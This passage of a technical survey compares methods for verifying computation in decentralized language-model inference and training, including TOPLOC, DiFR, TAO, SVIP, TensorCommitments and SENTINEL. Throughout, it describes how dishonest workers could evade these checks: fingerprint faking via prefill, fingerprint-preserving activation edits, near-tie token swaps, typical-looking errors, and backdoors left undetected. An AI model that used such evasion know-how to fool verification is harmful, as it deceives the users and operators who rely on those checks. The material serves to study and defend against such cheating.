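A verifier can check a worker by replaying its stage and measuring the distance between the two sets of activations. It allows a small distance, so if worker B should return 20, the verifier can accept 20.001 and reject 10.

### A formula for drift

Let h be the activations that a worker reports for a stage, and ĥ the activations that the verifier gets when it runs the same stage. The drift is

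d = ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖ĥ‖

The double bars stand for the norm of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose the stage outputs four numbers and the verifier's replay gives (4, 2, −2, 1). The norm of this reference is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. Three workers might then compare as follows:

| Worker | Reported activations | Norm of the difference | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a different GPU | 4.01, 2.02, −2.02, 1 | 0.03 | 0.6% |
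| Secretly compressed weights | 4.1, 2.2, −2.2, 1 | 0.3 | 6% |
| Saboteur that flips every sign | −4, −2, 2, −1 | 10 | 200% |

With a tolerance of 1 percent, the verifier accepts the first worker and rejects the other two.

Dividing the difference by the norm of the reference lets us compare drift across layers and models whose activations differ in size. A difference of 0.03 is 0.6% of a norm of 5, but 60% of a norm of 0.05.

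A single number for the whole list does not show where the differences are. In a list of 12,288 activations with a typical size of 1, the norm is about 111. If a worker changed one activation from 1 to 2, the drift would be only 0.9 percent. Some designs therefore compare individual activations or check how the differences are distributed.

"Activation drift" is a descriptive label for this kind of distance, but the systems below use their own names and formulas. TOPLOC counts mismatches and digit differences, and TAO sets error thresholds. DiFR is short for "divergence from reference".

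### Choosing a tolerance

To choose a tolerance, the verifier runs the same prompts on honest machines with different GPUs and software and measures each machine's drift. It then sets the tolerance above all or nearly all of these measurements.

A higher tolerance causes fewer false alarms but misses more deviations. Suppose honest drift averages 0.6 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the drift of a worker with slightly compressed weights averages 1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both follow a bell curve, a check of one token has these error rates:

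| Tolerance | False alarms | Missed deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.8% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 25% |

The verifier can reduce both errors by averaging the drift over several tokens. If the tokens' drifts are independent, averaging over nine tokens cuts the standard deviations to a third. At a tolerance of 0.8 percent, both error rates are then below 1 in 30,000. This works against a worker that uses the compressed weights throughout, but not against one that alters a single token.

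The results also depend on which honest machines are used. Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from several honest setups to test DiFR. For their 30-billion-parameter model, they excluded the software whose honest results deviated about as much as those produced with a compressed key-value cache. They think the user should decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

They also suggest a simpler method that does not require testing every honest setup. The verifier chooses the largest deviation it will accept, such as the effect of an 8-bit key-value cache, measures that effect on one trusted machine, and flags any worker that deviates more.

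A tolerance that fits every machine tested so far may still be too tight for the next one. If the verifier sets the tolerance at the largest drift measured on 20 honest machines, a 21st machine of the same general kind has about a 5 percent chance of exceeding it, which is one reason to add a safety margin.

### TOPLOC

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe a way to check whether a provider used the right model, prompt and number format. The obvious method would be to store all the last layer's activations and compare them with a replay. For 100,000 texts of 4,096 tokens from a model with 70 billion parameters, this would take 6.7 terabytes. TOPLOC reduces it to about 3.3 gigabytes by keeping only a few activations:

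1. While generating the answer, the worker takes the last layer's activations every 32 tokens and selects the 128 largest, ignoring their signs.
2. It fits a polynomial through the 128 pairs of position and value and sends the polynomial's coefficients.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the same model as one prefill and finds its own 128 largest activations.
4. For each of their positions, the verifier uses the polynomial to calculate the worker's value, then compares it with its own.

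Sending each position and value separately would take 768 bytes. The polynomial takes 258 bytes, with two for each of its 128 coefficients and two more that the verifier uses to decode the positions. The polynomial uses whole numbers and a modulus, so encoding the values adds no rounding. If the verifier looks up a position that was not among the worker's 128, the polynomial gives an unrelated value, which will usually count as a mismatch.

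TOPLOC uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. Small activations often result from large numbers that nearly cancel, so a tiny rounding difference can change them completely. Ong and colleagues compared the original computation with a replay for 2,000 answers. The exponents matched for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest activations, but for only 91.5 percent of all 4,096 activations.

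The exponent gives a floating-point number's scale, and the mantissa gives its leading digits. In decimal notation, 438 is 4.38 × 10², with an exponent of 2 and a mantissa of 4.38. Computers do the same with powers of two. For 16-bit numbers, the verifier rejects the answer if any of these is true:

- More than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.
- Where the exponents match, the mantissas differ on average by more than 10 units in the last binary digit.
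- The median of these mantissa differences is more than 8.

In the tests, honest workers and verifiers used A100 data-center GPUs, RTX 4090 consumer GPUs and three versions of the attention software. The table compares their exponents with those of workers that had changed something.

| What the worker ran | Differing exponents out of 128 (limit: 38) |
|---|---|
| Right model and prompt | at most 28 |
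| Added instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Added instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Added instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

The honest workers also stayed below both mantissa limits. Their highest average difference was 6.3 and their highest median was 4. TOPLOC caught every worker that used 16-bit numbers when the verifier expected 32-bit ones. Workers that used 32-bit numbers when the verifier expected 16-bit ones passed, which is harmless because 32-bit numbers are more precise.

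TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests, but they are weak evidence of its error rate on new hardware, because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analyzing the errors in their own experiments and compared only two types of GPU. They also found a small gap between 8-bit and 16-bit computation, so TOPLOC may reliably distinguish the two only when the worker and verifier have the same setup.

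Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect small deviations such as quantization. When they calibrated a new threshold for each comparison, the same measurements detected 4-bit weights after only a few tokens. So the fingerprint contained enough information, and the fixed thresholds caused the missed detections.

Ong and colleagues warn that a dishonest client could also search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, so that an honest worker fails the check. They suggest that the verifier may need to estimate how unstable each computation is and adjust the threshold accordingly.

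TOPLOC does not show which model wrote the text. A provider can write an answer with a small model, then run the large model over it once, as a prefill, to get valid fingerprints. This avoids nearly all of the large model's slow decoding. The verifier would find that the activations fit the text, even though the large model did not write it.

### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR checks the worker's choice of tokens. Many programs pick a token by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the one with the highest total. These random numbers, called Gumbel noise, come from a distribution that makes the choice follow the model's probabilities. If the worker and the verifier start from the same seed, they get the same noise, so they can choose different tokens only if their scores differ.

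Suppose the temperature is 1 and the verifier gets these values:

| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 7.5 | 0.9 | 8.4 |
| cat | 8.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| car | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

The verifier would pick "dog". It measures how far the worker's token c falls short of its own token v:

δ = (score of v + T × noise of v) − (score of c + T × noise of c)

T is the temperature. If the worker also chose "dog", δ is 0. If it chose "cat", δ is 0.2, which a fairly large rounding difference might explain. If it chose "car", δ is 5.3, which is far too large to be explained by rounding. A test that only counts matching tokens would count both "cat" and "car" as mismatches, without distinguishing between them.

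The verifier caps very large values so that a few tokens do not dominate, then averages δ over many tokens. A low cap is better for detecting quantization, which changes many scores slightly, while a high cap is better for detecting rare bugs. Choosing the cap well can reduce the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several versions of the test side by side.

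The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and used 2,000 prompts, which gave about a million tokens for each setup. Detection scores ran from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation) and counted only thresholds that flagged honest work at most 1 percent of the time. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with a score above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit key-value cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because more than 95 percent of tokens still matched and so had a δ of 0.

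Differences in hardware made small changes harder to detect. When the researchers pooled honest results from several GPU setups, the test could not reliably distinguish the 30-billion-parameter model running at a temperature of 1.1 from the same model at 1.0. When both sides used the same hardware, it could do so within a few thousand tokens.

A simpler test measures how unlikely the text is according to the correct model. It needs no seed, but a cheater can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its text was, on average, as likely as honest text. The simpler test then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

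Token-DiFR needs only the prompt, the answer, the seed and the provider's settings, so the provider has no extra data to compute or send. At temperature zero there is no random choice, so the verifier does not need the seed. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone can therefore test a provider of a public model today without its cooperation. However, a provider could run the right model only for requests at temperature zero. If it lets clients set the seed for ordinary requests, a verifier can later check any request in its log, and the provider cannot predict which one.

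In a split network, Token-DiFR can show that something went wrong but not at which stage, because only the last stage produces tokens. The verifier needs activations to find the stage.

### Activation-DiFR

Activation-DiFR compresses activations with a random projection. The worker multiplies its list of activations a by a table P to get a much shorter list, the fingerprint:

f = Pa

The worker and the verifier generate the same random projection P from a shared seed. The verifier replays the computation to get its own fingerprint f̂, then measures its distance from the worker's fingerprint, ‖f − f̂‖. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections approximately preserve distances between long lists of numbers.

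In the four-number example, let P have the rows (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½), so that each fingerprint has two numbers. The reference (4, 2, −2, 1) becomes (2.5, −0.5). The honest worker's fingerprint is (2.505, −0.515), at a distance of about 0.016 from the reference. The worker with compressed weights gets (2.55, −0.65), at a distance of about 0.16. The second distance is ten times the first, as it was for the full lists.

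This formula does not divide by the norm of the reference, so the verifier has to calibrate a separate tolerance for each model and layer.

Activations provide evidence even when the tokens match. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with a score above 0.999 from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed up to 300. Activation-DiFR also needed less data than TOPLOC. The table shows the average number of bytes per token a worker had to send for the verifier to detect an 8-bit key-value cache with a score of at least 0.999.

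| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, same GPU type | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 30 billion parameters, same GPU type | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 30 billion parameters, different GPU types | 7.25 | 32 |

Using different GPUs made the fingerprints about 26 times as large for Activation-DiFR and 57 times as large for TOPLOC. A network of volunteers would have to plan for this increase.

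Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider gains nothing by faking the fingerprints, because it has to run the right model to get valid ones. This is convincing for a provider that wants to save computation, but a saboteur could compute a valid fingerprint from the right activations and pass different ones to the next stage. If it knows P, it could even alter the activations without changing the fingerprint, since eight numbers cannot capture every change in 4,096 activations. To prevent this, the verifier could reveal the seed for P only after the worker has committed to the activations it sends.

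### TAO

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, set a separate tolerance for every operator, meaning each basic operation in the network, such as one matrix multiplication. They combine these tolerances with the kind of dispute that Verde uses:

1. The model's owner publishes Merkle roots for the weights and the list of operators, along with the tolerances.
2. A worker runs the model and commits to the input and output. If nobody objects within a set time, the result stands.
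3. A challenger who has rerun the model and found too large a difference can start a dispute. The worker divides the computation into several parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
4. The challenger names the first part whose output is outside the tolerance. By doing so, it accepts the outputs of all earlier parts, and therefore the input to this one.
5. They divide this part again, and continue until one operator is left. Other participants then check only that operator, using the input that both sides have accepted.

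To set the tolerances, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on several types of GPU and compared every operator's outputs between each pair of GPUs. For each percentile of the differences, such as the median or the maximum, they took the highest value across all inputs and pairs and multiplied it by three.

The tolerance is therefore a set of limits instead of a single number. Suppose the highest median difference between honest GPUs is 0.000001 and the largest single difference is 0.00001. Multiplying these by three gives limits of 0.000003 and 0.00003. If a worker adds 0.00001 to every output, the largest difference is within its limit but the median is not, so the worker fails. A worker that changes only a few outputs by a lot also fails, because the largest difference exceeds its limit even though the median does not.

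TAO also has a second kind of limit, which follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and needs no calibration. When a machine adds n numbers, its result ŝ can differ from the exact sum s by at most

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = ku / (1 − ku) and k = n − 1

Here u is the largest relative error from a single rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers of size 1, the limit is about 1. An honest machine's total error is usually much smaller because many of the individual rounding errors cancel. A statistical version of the formula that accounts for this gives a limit of about 0.06, which the error should exceed less than 0.1 percent of the time.

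In a dispute over a single operator, anyone can calculate this theoretical limit and reject a result outside it. If the result is within the limit, a small committee recomputes the operator and votes on whether the result meets the calibrated tolerances, which for language models are 100 to 1,000 times as tight as the limit. The vote is reliable only if most committee members are honest.

Yao and colleagues tested the limits against an attacker who knew all of them and could change activations throughout the network. The attacker used optimization to search for changes within the limits that would make the model choose a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often this worked, with ranges covering targets at different distances from the model's original choice.

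| Model | Calibrated tolerances | Statistical limit | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, an image classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-large, a text classifier | 0% | 0% | 15–59% |
| Qwen3-8B, a language model | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6–13% |

The calibrated tolerances stopped every attack even when the researchers tripled them, and they caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. But the attacker's targets were random tokens, most of which are very unlikely to begin with. On Qwen3-8B, the original token typically scored about 20 points higher than the target. The failed attacks reduced this gap by about 0.8 points on average, or by about 2 with the tripled tolerances. An attacker could therefore probably swap two tokens whose scores are less than 0.8 points apart, which means that the top token is less than about 2.2 times as likely as the other. Such near-ties are common enough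 in ordinary text that a saboteur could wait for one.

Yao and colleagues ran the models with 32-bit numbers, but providers usually serve language models with 16 bits or fewer. Those formats would need much wider calibrated tolerances, which would let an attacker make larger changes without being detected.

Recording the data for possible disputes added only 0.3 percent to the running time of Qwen3-8B, but a challenger needs about as much computing power as the worker.

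### SVIP

*SVIP* (2025) avoids the replay by having the provider return a processed version of the model's activations with the answer. A small network has learned to map the right model's activations to a label calculated from the prompt. If the returned activations do not produce that label, the user concludes that they came from a different model. The idea resembles HashCheck in CheckNet, which predicts a code for the output from the input.

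A dishonest provider could try to learn which activations produce the right labels and fake them without running the large model. To make this harder, SVIP includes a secret list of numbers in the procedure and changes the list regularly.

The check takes less than 0.01 seconds per prompt. It misses fewer than 5 percent of substitutions and wrongly flags fewer than 3 percent of honest answers. A user who sends 100 prompts should expect up to three false alarms from an honest provider and at least 95 alarms from one that always uses a substitute. A single alarm is weak evidence of substitution, but the two providers are easy to tell apart over many prompts.

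Someone has to train the small network for each model, which took 261 minutes in a test by Baser and colleagues. Ong and colleagues object that a trusted party has to do this training and repeat it when the secret changes. They also point out that a provider might learn the secret by signing up as a client. SVIP suits users who cannot run the model and mainly worry about substitution. It is less suited to finding a small change in one answer, because its network is trained to recognize the model's usual activations.

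### Checking each stage on the input it received

When several workers share a network, the verifier can measure drift after every stage. There are two possible references. One comes from running the whole network correctly from the original prompt. The other comes from running only the stage in question, fₖ, on hₖ₋₁, the activations that this worker actually received. The drift from the second reference is

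dₖ = ‖hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖ / ‖fₖ(hₖ₋₁)‖

In the earlier example, where A adds 2, B should multiply by 4 but sends 10 instead of 20, and C subtracts 1, the two references give these results:

| Worker | Received | Sent | Result in a correct run | Drift from the correct run | Replay on actual input | Drift from that replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 5 | 0% |
| B | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 50% |
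| C | 10 | 9 | 19 | 53% | 9 | 0% |

Only the replay on actual inputs clears C.

*SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), from Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, describes a second version of TOPLOC for a network in which each machine runs one stage of a model. If the final output passes verification, the system treats all the workers as honest and pays them. If it fails, a verifier replays the stages in order, finds the first faulty one and withholds that worker's reward. The verifier does not need the workers' actual activations for this, because its replay agrees with their results at every stage before the first fault. The new version also uses reproducible Gumbel noise to check the choice of tokens, much as Token-DiFR does.

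Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* reports that more than 1,250 GPUs, from consumer cards to data-center models, joined the run in three days and produced four million worked solutions to reasoning tasks. The run shows that volunteers can serve a model in stages, but the description of the new method gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how well the check finds cheaters.

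The shortcut can lead the verifier to blame the wrong worker if a small error grows. Suppose the tolerance is 1 percent, B introduces a drift of 0.8 percent, and C's layers enlarge it to 1.2 percent. C's stage is the first to exceed the tolerance, although C did nothing wrong. Dolatabadi and colleagues warned about this problem. If the verifier replays C's layers on the input C received, C's drift is close to zero.

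Replaying a stage on its actual inputs also allows a tighter tolerance. Those inputs include the honest rounding from earlier stages, so the verifier measures only the rounding of one stage. Suppose each stage adds at most 0.1 percent of rounding error and enlarges earlier differences by a fifth. At the eighth stage, an honest result could differ by up to 1.65 percent from a full correct run, but by only 0.1 percent from a replay of that stage. With a tolerance of 0.3 percent, the verifier would also catch B's 0.8 percent difference. How much this helps depends on the model and the number format. In their 32-bit tests, Yao and colleagues found that differences between GPUs did not grow steadily from layer to layer.

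In a language model, a stage's input includes its key-value cache as well as the latest token. If B sent bad activations for the 50th token, they still affect C's results for the 51st, so the verifier has to replay C on all the activations C has received so far. It can process them together, as a prefill.

The verifier also needs proof of what those activations were. If C says that it received 10 and B says that it sent 20, the replay can't show who is lying. B can sign a hash of each set of activations it sends, and C can refuse to continue until the signed hash matches what it received. The hashes must match exactly, and they can because both workers hold copies of the same data. The verifier can't run the replay from a hash alone, so someone has to keep the full activations or send them to the verifier.

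With these records, a verifier can check one stage without holding the others, and different verifiers can check different stages at the same time. Checking all the stages of one request still takes as much computation as replaying the whole network.

### Changes that fade before the last layer

Baser and colleagues developed TensorCommitments, which uses polynomials to commit to activations, partly because they were dissatisfied with TOPLOC. They argue that checking the last layer can miss changes that have little effect on that layer's largest activations. Their examples include noise in early layers, small edits to the weights, and prompts with a name or an adjective replaced.

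In their tests, TOPLOC detected about 83 percent of attacks overall and TensorCommitments 96 percent. The two performed about equally well on instructions like the one to praise tacos. TensorCommitments did better by 12 percent when the attacker added noise and by 48 percent when the attacker altered the prompt in ways designed to preserve the fingerprint. The researchers also tried three ways for a provider to save computation:

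| Change | Detected by TOPLOC | Detected by TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping layers | 97% | 99% |
| Replacing weights with a simpler approximation | 73% | 92% |
| Compressing weights to 4 bits | 62% | 90% |

These figures don't separate missing evidence from a badly set threshold. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights from the same fingerprints by recalibrating the threshold, so the last row does not show that the last layer lacked the evidence. Oddly, the comparison also gives a detection rate of 0 percent for a method that stores all the last layer's activations, even though these include the 128 that TOPLOC checks.

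The last layer may even be a good place to detect ordinary substitution, since Anchuri and colleagues found discrepancies in the late layers. The criticism is more serious for sabotage, where an attacker can design a change that does not show up in the fingerprint.

A commitment alone does not solve this problem, so Baser and colleagues add audits. The verifier requests an activation and its input values, checks them all against the commitment, and recomputes the activation from the model's weights. It accepts a small difference between the reported and recomputed activations. Like a replay on actual inputs, this measures an error where it arises, before later layers can hide it.

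The verifier still has to choose which layers to audit. Baser and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, so that an attacker cannot just avoid the layers ranked most important. With entirely random choices, 10.6 percent of attacks changed the output without detection, compared with 4.2 percent when the verifier used the importance ranking three-quarters of the time.

In a split network, checking every stage removes this choice. Noise added in an early layer is then measured at the end of that stage, perhaps ten layers later, instead of at the end of the whole network. If the noise has almost disappeared by then, the next worker receives nearly correct activations.

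If someone replaces a name in the prompt before it reaches the first worker, every stage can still process its input correctly and pass a replay on that input. To detect the change, the verifier has to start the first stage's replay from the prompt that the client sent.

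## Measuring activation drift against running statistics

Replaying a training step takes as much computation as the original step. SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues developed at Pluralis, avoids replay by keeping a running average of what the workers at each stage have recently sent and measuring how far each worker's activations and gradients are from that average.

This works because large training runs give each stage to several workers. In the main test, the model had 16 stages with eight workers each. Workers at the same stage have the same weights but process different texts, so their activations differ while following the same general pattern.

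The verifiers are trusted machines between the stages, and everything the workers send passes through them. Pluralis' training system already has suitable machines, called trainers. Snewin explains that they carry activations and gradients from one worker to the next and need no GPU. For a model with 4 billion parameters, Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a trainer would cost about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker.

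### The algorithm

SENTINEL starts with a warm-up of about 1,000 steps in which only honest workers take part, so that the verifiers can learn what normal values look like. After that, the verifier at each stage does the following in every step:

1. It measures the distance between each worker's activations and the running average.
2. It flags any worker whose distance is outside the normal range.
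3. It updates the running average with the activations of the workers it did not flag.

The update is an exponential moving average, in which older values gradually lose weight:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)h̄ₜ

Here mₜ is the running average after step t, and h̄ₜ is the average of the unflagged workers' activations in that step. For activations, β is 0.9, so h̄ₜ has a weight of 0.1. The verifier averages gradients the same way, with a β of 0.8.

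It measures the distance in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference is the average gap between the worker's numbers and the running average.
- The normalized Euclidean distance first rescales both lists to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the squared differences.
- The sign flip ratio is the share of numbers whose sign is the opposite of the running average's.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both lists onto random directions and compares how the resulting values are distributed.

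Different attacks affect different measures. If a worker triples all its activations, for instance, the sign flip ratio stays the same but the mean absolute difference rises. The verifier flags a worker if any of the four measures is out of range. In a test with mixed attacks, all four measures together did better than any single one. With only the normalized Euclidean distance, SENTINEL missed a quarter of the attackers and training collapsed.

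The normal range comes from the distances that the verifier accepted in the last 100 steps. It flags a worker with distance Γ if

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

where q₂ is the median of the accepted distances, and q₁ and q₃ are their 25th and 75th percentiles. The difference q₃ − q₁ is the interquartile range, which a few extreme values hardly affect. For activations, k usually starts at 1.5. The verifier raises k if too many of the stored distances fall outside the range and lowers it if too few do.

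In this extension of the earlier example, four workers hold worker B's stage, which multiplies by 4. The running average of their outputs is 20. The accepted distances have a median of 2 and an interquartile range of 2 (from 1 to 3). With k = 1.5, the verifier flags distances of 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 5 or more.

| Worker | Received | Sent | Distance from 20 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 6 | 24 | 4 | accept |
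| B2 | 5.5 | 22 | 2 | accept |
| B3 | 4.25 | 17 | 3 | accept |
| B4 | 5 | −20 | 40 | flag |

B4 flipped the sign of its result. The other three results average 21, so the new running average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 21 = 20.1. If the verifier had included B4, the running average would have fallen to about 19.1.

The range can also have a lower limit. With thousands of activations, an honest worker's results are rarely very close to the running average, so a lower limit could catch a worker that simply sent the average itself.

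The verifier bans a worker after five violations and forgives one violation after 100 clean steps in a row. It bans a worker immediately if the distance is about 100 times the limit. If it flags more than half of a stage's workers at once, it treats this as a change in training itself and drops the flags. An attacker who controlled most of a stage would benefit from this rule, so SENTINEL needs an honest majority at every stage. It also needs honest workers at the first stage and the last two, which handle the training data and the loss.

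### Anomalies from earlier stages

B's bad activations can make the next worker, C, appear to be at fault, so the verifier that flags B warns the later verifiers about that batch of texts. They then do not count anomalies in the batch against C or include the batch in their running averages. Gradients travel the other way, so a warning about a bad gradient goes to the earlier stages.

The workers are not told, and training continues. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the tainted gradients with the running average, so the bad batch has little effect on the weights even before B is banned.

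C escapes blame only if the verifier flags B. If B's change stays just inside the normal range and C's layers enlarge it, the verifier blames C, and SENTINEL cannot clear C because it does not replay the computation. Because the verifiers skip tainted batches, B could also get caught deliberately so that an accomplice at a later stage could tamper with the same batch without being flagged.

### Detection in tests

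For the main test, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. They simulated the 128 workers on servers with eight GPUs each and made two of the eight workers at each attacked stage malicious. The table shows some of the results. Precision is the share of flagged workers that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that SENTINEL detected. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

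| What the attackers sent | Precision | Recall | Average steps until ban | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations: values from 100 steps earlier | 89% | 100% | 13 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations: 30% of signs flipped | 89% | 100% | 71 | 3.84 | 4.57 |
| Activations: correct values plus noise | 85% | 92% | 15 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
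| Gradients: random numbers | 100% | 100% | 1 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients: noise imitating the real values' average and spread | 100% | 79% | 211 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients: all signs flipped | 0% | 0% | never | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 0% | never | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL stopped every attack in the table that would have wrecked training, usually within a few steps of the five-violation minimum. It missed all the workers that flipped gradient signs. Oddly, flipping 1 percent of the signs did more harm than flipping all of them.

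The running average was essential. When the researchers set β to 0, so that the verifier compared workers with only the latest average, precision against old activations fell to 23 percent and the loss rose to 6.25.

Larger tests used a mixture of attacks, with three of the eight workers at each attacked stage malicious:

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 128 workers, three datasets | 82–92% | 87–92% |
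| 4 billion parameters, 176 workers | 95% | 69% |
| SWARM, gradient attacks only | 100% | 75% |
| SWARM, activation and gradient attacks | 100% | 66.7% |

SWARM is a system for training over the internet in which trainers send each batch to any free worker at the next stage. In this test, the 128 workers were separate cloud machines that compressed what they sent by 96 percent. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the low recall to attacks too weak to disrupt training. The loss did keep falling, but the run lasted only 2,500 steps, so it provides little evidence about damage that builds up slowly.

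Free routing also makes a missed attacker more dangerous. Each trainer keeps its own running averages, but every trainer eventually sends batches through the same bad worker. If nobody catches that worker, it can distort every trainer's averages, and honest workers at the same stage may then look abnormal.

False accusations were a problem in some of the other tests. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model and attackers that sent old activations, precision was only 37.5 percent, so SENTINEL accused five honest workers for every three attackers. When attackers coordinated, performance held up with as many as 60 percent of them acting at the same time, but false alarms increased sharply above that level.

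The researchers also tried an attacker that knew the method. It kept a running average of its own signals and sent slightly outdated averages plus noise, shifted toward a target of its choice. SENTINEL caught every such worker. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain that an attacker sees only its own signals, while the verifier's average comes mostly from honest workers. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one strategy, and they acknowledge that the method may fail against some others.

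### Typical values and correct values

A replay tests whether a worker's values are right for the input it received. SENTINEL tests whether they look like the values that other workers send. In the example with a running average of 20 and a limit of 5, the two tests can give opposite results:

| Received | Correct result | Sent | Distance from 20 | SENTINEL's decision | Drift from a replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
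| 4 | 16 | 22 | 2 | accept | 37.5% |
| 7 | 28 | 28 | 8 | flag | 0% |

The first worker sends a wrong result that happens to be typical. The second worker processes an unusual input correctly and receives a violation.

Training reduces the second problem. A worker's batch in the main test had 12 texts, so one strange text had a limited effect on the distance. A single user request would vary more, so the same method would cause more false alarms outside training. The forgiveness rule also protects a worker that occasionally receives an unusual batch.

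Typical-looking errors seem harder to produce in a real network than in this example. In the main test, SENTINEL caught every worker that sent activations from 100 steps earlier, even though those activations had been correct for the texts they were computed from. The weights change during training, so old activations may no longer fit the current pattern. This cannot fully explain the result, because detection of old gradients stayed high even when the delay was very short.

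But some wrong values passed as normal. In the test with 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL caught none of the workers that added noise to correct activations. In the test with 256 workers and the smaller model, it caught only 26 percent of these noise-adding workers.

### The convergence guarantee

Dolatabadi and colleagues support these results with a theorem about how much undetected attackers can disturb training:

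(1/T) Σ E‖∇L(θₜ)‖² ≤ (L₀ − L*)/(αT) + (C₂ζ² + Dσ²)/α

The left side is the average squared size of the gradient over T training steps. It is near zero when training is near a stationary point, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. On the right, L₀ is the loss at the start and L* is a value the loss can never fall below. The term containing them shrinks as training goes on. The other term remains, and it contains σ, the ordinary randomness of training, and ζ, the most that undetected attackers can change the gradient. α, C₂ and D depend on the training settings.

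For attackers at one stage, the theorem gives

ζ = γGτ / (λ(1 + γ))

where γ is the share of that stage's workers that are malicious, τ is the detection limit, λ is how strongly the distance measure reacts to a change, and G is how much the network can amplify one. Halving the limit therefore halves ζ. With no attackers, ζ is 0 and the bound matches the standard result for ordinary training. However, G can be very large for early stages, because it multiplies the possible amplification of all later ones. If each of ten later stages can double a change, G includes a factor of 1,024.

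The proof shows that a sufficiently small change will not trigger an alarm, but then relies on the unproven converse, that any change that triggers no alarm must be small. In the example, the worker that sent 22 instead of 16 was off by 6, more than the detection limit of 5, and still passed. A weaker bound does hold for the mean absolute difference. If the correct and false values are both less than 5 from the running average, they are less than 10 apart. But this bound allows errors as large as the normal differences between texts.

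The theorem also assumes a fixed detection limit and training with momentum SGD, whereas the experiments used adaptive limits and AdamW. The theorem further assumes that a small change in the activations changes each distance measure only slightly. This is untrue of the sign flip ratio, because changing an activation from 0.001 to −0.001 flips its sign.

Finally, fewer than half of the workers at each stage may be malicious. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest assigning workers to stages at random and prove that this gives every stage an honest majority with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the total number of malicious workers is no more than

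dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

for p stages with d workers each. For 16 stages of 100 workers and a probability of 99 percent, the formula allows about 490 malicious workers out of 1,600. For stages of eight workers, as in the main test, the result is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. If a quarter of all workers were malicious and the assignment were random, there would be about an 86 percent chance that at least half the workers at one or more of the 16 stages were malicious. The experiments avoided this by fixing the number of attackers at each stage.

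### The harm from undetected changes

Dolatabadi and colleagues respond to concerns about missed attacks by arguing that those attacks do little harm. They compared more than 75 attack setups and found that SENTINEL was better at catching the attacks that raised the loss most.

The missed attacks did not make training collapse, but some noticeably worsened the model. The undetected sign flips in the main test raised the loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99, which corresponds to a perplexity 8 to 19 percent higher. Doubling the model's size to 1.2 billion parameters, with no attack, lowered the loss to 3.72 after the same number of steps, a smaller change than the worst of these attacks caused.

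The reply applies to attackers who want to stop training or make the model worse at predicting text, because the loss measures that kind of damage. Backdoors fall outside it because they can leave the loss almost unchanged. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* reports that an attacker controlling only one middle stage could plant a backdoor while the model kept its performance on the task it was learning. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats SENTINEL does not address.

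They also leave out attacks on privacy. A worker could do all its computations correctly but study the activations it receives to learn about the training data. Even a full replay would not expose this worker, because it never sends a wrong value.

A low loss also doesn't show that every worker earned its pay. If one of eight workers at a stage sends plausible noise, the other seven may keep the training on course while the eighth still gets paid.

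## How traps, commitments, proofs and drift checks compare

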